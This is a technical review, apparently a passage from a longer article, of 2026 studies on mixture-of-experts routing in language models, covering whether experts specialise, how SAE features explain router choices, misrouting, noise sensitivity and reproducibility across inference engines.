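In *RouterInterp*, Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde (2026) argue that each expert handles several largely unrelated topics, which they call the superposed specialisation hypothesis. Every expert must handle many topics because text contains far more narrow topics, such as anatomy or the punctuation of C code, than a layer has experts. Under the alternative, which they call the domain specialisation hypothesis, an expert's topics would be related, like anatomy, diseases and surgery.

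They give two reasons to expect a single expert to handle unrelated topics. First, topics that rarely occur together interfere less inside one expert. Second, training penalises uneven use of experts, and if a batch covers few subjects, the penalty pushes the router to spread each subject over many experts. The second reason looks weak for OLMoE, which was trained on batches of 4 million tokens that probably covered many subjects. It could still apply if the training code computed the penalty on smaller pieces of the batch.

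To test the proposal, Lasy and colleagues used sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on OLMoE-1B-7B and gpt-oss-20b. They took the 20 SAE features that best predicted each expert, had a language model describe every feature, and grouped the descriptions by meaning into about 50 clusters. If an expert specializes in a single subject, its features should all fall into one cluster. On average, each expert's features occupied 10.8 clusters in the last layer of OLMoE and 11.3 in layer 20 of gpt-oss-20b, compared with 16.6 for random assignment.

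That is good evidence against each expert having one narrow subject, but weaker evidence against broad subjects, because the features of a purely medical expert could easily spread over several of the 50 clusters. The selection rule also gives each feature to at most one expert, which may make experts look more scattered than they are. The result is still well below the random figure, so an expert's topics are somewhat related.

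In a second check, Lasy and colleagues ran about 10 million tokens from 16 sources, including legal, scientific and code collections, through gpt-oss-20b. Most experts received tokens from each source roughly in proportion to its share of the total, but a few received a much higher proportion from sources such as GitHub or ArXiv.

### How RouterInterp explains an expert

RouterInterp, the method that gives the paper its name, starts from a margin:

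mᵢ = sᵢ − τᵢ

Here sᵢ is expert i's routing logit and τᵢ is the K-th highest logit among the other experts. The router selects expert i when the margin is positive. For the lowest-scoring selected expert, the margin equals the gap that the replay code saves.

The method then estimates how much each SAE feature contributes to the margin:

c = z · (d · ∇m)

where z is the feature's strength, d is its decoder vector, and ∇m is the direction in which a change to the activation raises the margin fastest. Suppose expert 7 has a margin of 0.2 and a feature contributes 0.5. Removing the feature would lower the margin to about −0.3, and the router would drop the expert.

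A feature's score for an expert is its average positive contribution on tokens where the router selects the expert, minus the same average on all other tokens. Ranking features by this score predicted routing better than two simpler rankings, one based on how active a feature was with and without the expert and the other on how closely its decoder vector matched the router's weights.

Lasy and colleagues keep the top 45 features per expert. For each feature, they collect two sets of passages where it is active, one where the router selects the expert and one where it does not. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 reads both sets and writes one description. The description of one randomly picked expert in layer 12 of gpt-oss-20b covers injuries such as bruises, code and scientific notation, the last syllables of brand names, and electronic components such as diodes.

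OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna then uses the description to judge which of 100 new passages contain tokens that the expert processed; 15 of them do. The F1 score combines precision (the share of the passages it picked that were correct) and recall (the share of the 15 that it found).

| Method | gpt-oss-20b | OLMoE-1B-7B |
|---|---|---|
| RouterInterp | 0.49 | 0.60 |
| Description from passages where the expert changed the residual stream most | 0.38 | 0.31 |
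| List of the 100 tokens most often sent to the expert | 0.30 | 0.34 |
| Always answering yes | 0.26 | 0.26 |

A stronger baseline on gpt-oss-20b, a description written without any SAE from passages routed to the expert, scored 0.42. The features therefore add something, but their score was only 0.49, and on average more than half of the passages that the judge picked were wrong. The scores also depend heavily on the test. The method in the second row had reported scores above 0.8 for most experts in its developers' own tests, but half of those test passages were positive, so always answering yes would have scored 0.67.

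A separate test left out the descriptions and trained simple classifiers to predict the selected experts from the features. The classifiers reached an F1 of 0.73 in layer 12 of gpt-oss-20b, against 0.59 with the same number of individual neurons and 0.30 with token counts. Layer 16 was an exception, where neurons did better than features (0.56 against 0.44). The SAE reconstructs activations least accurately there, so the method's performance depends on the quality of the SAE.

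### Routing as geometry

Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick (2026), in *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs*, are more doubtful that people can make sense of routing. They start from the fact that the router is one matrix multiplication. For two tokens with router inputs x₁ and x₂ and routing logits s₁ and s₂,

‖s₁ − s₂‖ ≤ ‖W‖ · ‖x₁ − x₂‖

where ‖W‖ is the most that the router matrix can stretch a vector. Wang and colleagues prove a tighter version that counts mainly the directions in which real activations vary. Similar inputs therefore get similar logits, but the reverse fails, because the router may ignore a direction in which two inputs differ greatly. In their view, specialisation comes from how the model arranges its activations and tells us little about the experts themselves. The bound covers the logits but not the selected set, which can still change at a near-tie.

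In one test, they ran solutions that 60 models had written for 30 competition maths problems through three mixture-of-experts models. For each solution, they listed the most-used experts that together covered 80% of its routing, then measured the overlap between lists (shared experts divided by all experts on either list). The lists for different models' solutions to the same problem overlapped by about 60%, no more than the lists for one model's solutions to different problems. The lists for repeated solutions to the same problem by the same model overlapped much more.

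The 60% figure is hard to interpret without knowing how long the lists are. If each list held three-quarters of the experts, two random lists would also overlap by 60%. The comparison between the groups doesn't have this problem, and it suggests that the writer's style affects routing at least as much as the mathematical content does.

Routing measured on prompts can also be misleading. In the later layers of gpt-oss-20b, an exam question and a passage about the history of Wimbledon used nearly identical experts while the model processed them, but their routing diverged once it began generating text. When Wang and colleagues kept only the 12 most-used of the 32 experts in each of the last two layers, the model's loss rose by less than 10% on prompts but substantially on generated text. They suspect that the model always begins its reasoning in much the same way, so the last layers prepare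 similar output whatever the prompt. ERNIE-4.5-21B, which does not produce such reasoning, showed no comparable effect.

Two other studies emphasise that models rely mainly on a small group of experts. *MoE Lens* (2026) found some specialisation by subject, but experts outside this small group contributed little. *The Illusion of Specialization* (2026) describes a "standing committee" of experts that models use for every subject. Wang and colleagues suggest that this committee reflects information that all texts share, such as syntax.

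Wang and colleagues disagree with RouterInterp less than the titles suggest. Both groups trace routing to the activations, and RouterInterp explains it with a tool for interpreting activations. They differ on how well this approach can explain routing. Wang and colleagues consider expert specialisation at least as hard to understand as the activations, and understanding those remains an open problem. Lasy and colleagues already count F1 scores of 0.49 and 0.60 as meaningful understanding.

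The studies also differ on whether subject matter affects routing. Wang and colleagues found that maths pages and general web pages tend to use different experts, whereas Lasy and colleagues found most experts close to the overall rate for every source. Both findings can be true, because many small shifts or a few experts with strong preferences can separate two collections while the typical expert hardly changes.

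### Whether the router picks the best experts

A router could send a token to an expert that isn't the most useful one for it. In *When Are Experts Misrouted?*, Yoon, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this on correct solutions that a model had written to hard maths problems. At one token and one layer, they replaced the router's experts with other sets of the same size, drawn at random from the 32 highest-scoring experts with a preference for high scores. They ran the rest of the model unchanged and measured the probability of the next token in the solution. At each position, they compared 33 sets, the router's own and 32 alternatives.

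The study classed tokens as confident when the average probability under the alternatives was above 0.9, ambiguous when it was between 0.5 and 0.9, and fragile when it was 0.5 or less. The table covers the last layer of Qwen3-30B-A3B.

| | Confident | Ambiguous | Fragile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of tokens | 78.7% | 14.3% | 6.9% |
| Probability with the router's experts | 99.6% | 77.9% | 40.2% |
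| Probability with the best of the 33 sets | 99.8% | 88.9% | 60.6% |
| Router's set was the best | 51.9% | 1.5% | 0.8% |

The pattern was similar in GPT-OSS-20B, DeepSeek-V2-Lite and OLMoE. For fragile tokens in Qwen3-30B-A3B, the gap between the best set of experts and the router's set was 11.4 points in the first layer and 20.4 in the last. Yoon and colleagues attribute the pattern to training, in which the loss gives the router no signal about experts that did not run.

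The 20-point gap overstates the router's error. The best of 33 attempts will beat almost any single attempt, even if the attempts differ only by chance, and the router has to choose a set before the next token is known. The router's set was among the top ten for 37% of fragile tokens, slightly more than the 30% expected by chance. Yoon and colleagues also note that the actual next token may have been a matter of chance.

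They therefore retrained only the last layer's router, less than 0.001% of the parameters, to choose the better sets more often. On 90 competition problems with 160 answers each, both models became slightly more likely to get at least one correct answer in several tries. They call this a minimal existence check, which is fair. Some of the gap comes from routing choices that could have been better, but the study does not show how much.

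Li replaced the top-K rule in IBM's Granite-3.1 3B, one layer at a time, with random sampling that favoured high-scoring experts. Changing either of the first two layers sharply reduced accuracy, but changing most middle or later layers barely affected it. If other experts often do nearly as well, describing when the router selects an expert doesn't establish that the model needs that expert there.

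### Noise before the attention step

Li also tested how easily small disturbances change the selected experts. Li added random noise to every token's vector just before a layer's attention step, then compared the experts selected in that layer with and without the noise. Doing this for one layer at a time kept earlier disturbances from building up. The noise on each element had a standard deviation of

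σ = γL

where L is the average length of the token vectors and γ ranged from 0.001 to 0.05. The overlap measure was again the number of experts in both sets divided by the number in either.

The overlap fell sharply from γ = 0.005 upwards. At γ = 0.01, the least stable of Granite's 32 layers were 0–1, 5–8, 19–20 and 28–31, with an average overlap of 0.650. Granite uses eight experts per token. Replacing one gives an overlap of 7/9 (0.78) and replacing two gives 6/10 (0.60), so the noise typically replaced one or two in these layers.

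Li and Wicker (2026), in *Variational Routing*, repeated the test on a fine-tuned Qwen1.5-MoE, which uses four experts per token. The second column below converts their noise levels into the length of the noise relative to the token's vector. They label the levels σ in their results, but the values match γ in their method, so the conversion uses them as γ.

| γ | Noise length relative to the vector | Overlap, ordinary router | Overlap, modified router |
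|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 4.5% | 0.938 | 0.956 |
| 0.002 | 9% | 0.924 | 0.946 |
| 0.005 | 23% | 0.614 | 0.672 |
| 0.010 | 45% | 0.532 | 0.612 |

Replacing one of a token's four experts gives an overlap of 0.6 for that token. If no token had more than one expert replaced, an overlap of 0.938 means that about 15% of tokens had one replaced, and 0.614 means that nearly every token did.

The noise is far larger than rounding error, although Li describes it as minimal. When γ is 1%, the noise added to each element has a standard deviation of 1% of the vector's length. Across all 2,048 elements, the noise has a total length of γ times the square root of 2,048, or about 45% of the vector's length. Rounding a number to BF16 changes it by at most 1/256, or 0.4%. The smallest noise in the table is therefore more than ten times as large as one rounding of the whole vector, and the largest is more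 than 100 times as large.

Noise at γ = 0.005 is closer to the effect of compressing a model. *DECK* found a cosine similarity of 0.98 between 4-bit and 16-bit activations, which corresponds to a difference of about 20% of the activation vector's length.

These tests therefore don't measure how often rounding changes experts. They also deliberately prevent rounding differences from accumulating from layer to layer. This may be why Li found the first two layers among the least stable, while Ma and colleagues found the fewest differences between SGLang and Megatron in the first layer of Qwen3-30B-A3B. The models also differ, and Li warns that the layer pattern is specific to Granite. For Qwen1.5-MoE, two engines selected different experts in 15% of decisions, about the same share that the smallest noise changed. This may be a coincidence, but it suggests that accumulated differences between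 engines can disturb routing more than a single rounding would.

The modified router in the last column predicts a spread of possible logits for each token, draws 35 samples, averages the resulting probabilities and then takes the top K. The headline claim of a 38% gain in stability matches the gain in Li's Granite test, from 0.650 to 0.897. The largest gain for Qwen1.5-MoE is 15%. Because the method changes the model's routing, it can't help explain what the original router did.

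### What the studies recorded

None of these papers records enough to repeat its main experiment token by token.

| Study | Recorded or released | Left out | Routing data analysed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lasy and colleagues | Code, prompts, layer and hook point, public SAEs for gpt-oss-20b | Model revision, seed, number format, engine | Logits and expert numbers |
| Wang and colleagues | Formulas for the measures | Code, number format, engine | Logits and expert numbers |
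| Yoon and colleagues | Seed, BF16, GPU type, versions of vLLM, Transformers and PyTorch | Model revision | Logits and expert numbers |
| Li | Code and hyperparameters | Overlap per layer as numbers (shown only in charts) | Expert numbers |
| Li and Wicker | Model names, hyperparameters, core code | Exact model revisions | Expert numbers |

Yoon and colleagues come closest to identical tokens, but their seed, 42, fixes which problems they sampled, not the text the model generated. They used vLLM 0.10.1, which predates support for returning expert choices for replay. The main text names the model as Qwen3-30B-A3B, but the appendix specifies Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct-2507, which has different weights, so a replication could use the wrong model. Publishing the token IDs of the solutions would let others repeat the analysis on the same text without regenerating it.

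RouterInterp's released code may fix some settings that the paper doesn't mention. The SAEs would still be a problem for OLMoE, because Lasy and colleagues trained their own, and a different seed would produce partly different features. The descriptions and scores also depend on Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Luna, closed-weight models that their developers could change or withdraw. Another group could reproduce the ranking of methods, but probably not the exact scores.

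Wang and colleagues define their measures precisely enough that others can rewrite the analysis and test the findings without code. Li's code is the best starting point for repeating the noise test, but comparing individual layers requires reading the values off a chart or running the test again. For all five studies, the achievable grade of reproducibility is "same scientific finding".

Better records would need little storage. For the million tokens used to train RouterInterp's classifiers on gpt-oss-20b, the expert indices would take 96 megabytes and all the routing logits about 1.5 gigabytes.

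### Which findings a change of experts could overturn

Averages over many tokens should change little between inference engines. Suppose two engines disagree on 10% of gpt-oss-20b's routing decisions, the rate Ma and colleagues found for Qwen3-30B-A3B, and each disagreement replaces one of the four experts. About 2.5% of the expert assignments would differ, and a classifier that predicted one engine perfectly would still score about 0.975 on the other. That loss of 0.025 is much smaller than the gap between RouterInterp's features, which scored 0.73, and neurons, which scored 0.59. For the same reason, the comparison of maths solutions, the probability gaps for fragile tokens and the average overlap under noise should also change little.

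Yoon and colleagues compared all 33 sets for the same text in the same model, so their result depends little on whether the router's set in the analysis is exactly the one used when the model wrote the solution.

Claims about the highest-scoring expert are safer than claims about the lowest-scoring selected one. Wang and colleagues kept only the 1,200 most important of 2,048 directions in the activations of 50,000 tokens. The top expert stayed the same for most tokens, but the sixth-ranked expert changed for more than 40%. Removing those directions disturbs the activations much more than rounding does, but near-ties at the cutoff make the last-ranked experts the most vulnerable to rounding too.

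The path of a single token through the layers is much less stable evidence. Wang and colleagues plotted the experts that gpt-oss-20b used for the word "apple" in an everyday sentence and in one about coding, to show that routing depends on context. The overlap was high in the first layer and lower in later ones. Context is a plausible cause, but differences between engines also became more common with depth in Qwen3-30B-A3B. If each layer had a 10% chance of differing, two or three of gpt-oss-20b's 24 layers would differ on average even for the same sentence. Running each sentence several times in different batches would show how much of the difference comes from context.

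The effect of removing one expert is the evidence most vulnerable to routing differences, because it can disappear entirely. In the earlier near-tie, SGLang selected expert 40 and Megatron selected expert 77. If a researcher removes expert 40 in SGLang, expert 77 takes its place and the layer's output changes. The same removal changes nothing in Megatron, where expert 77 was already running. Researchers using SGLang would therefore report that expert 40 matters for that token, while those using Megatron would report that it does not.

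Averaging over thousands of tokens reduces the problem, and reporting each token's margin would let readers tell secure cases from doubtful ones.
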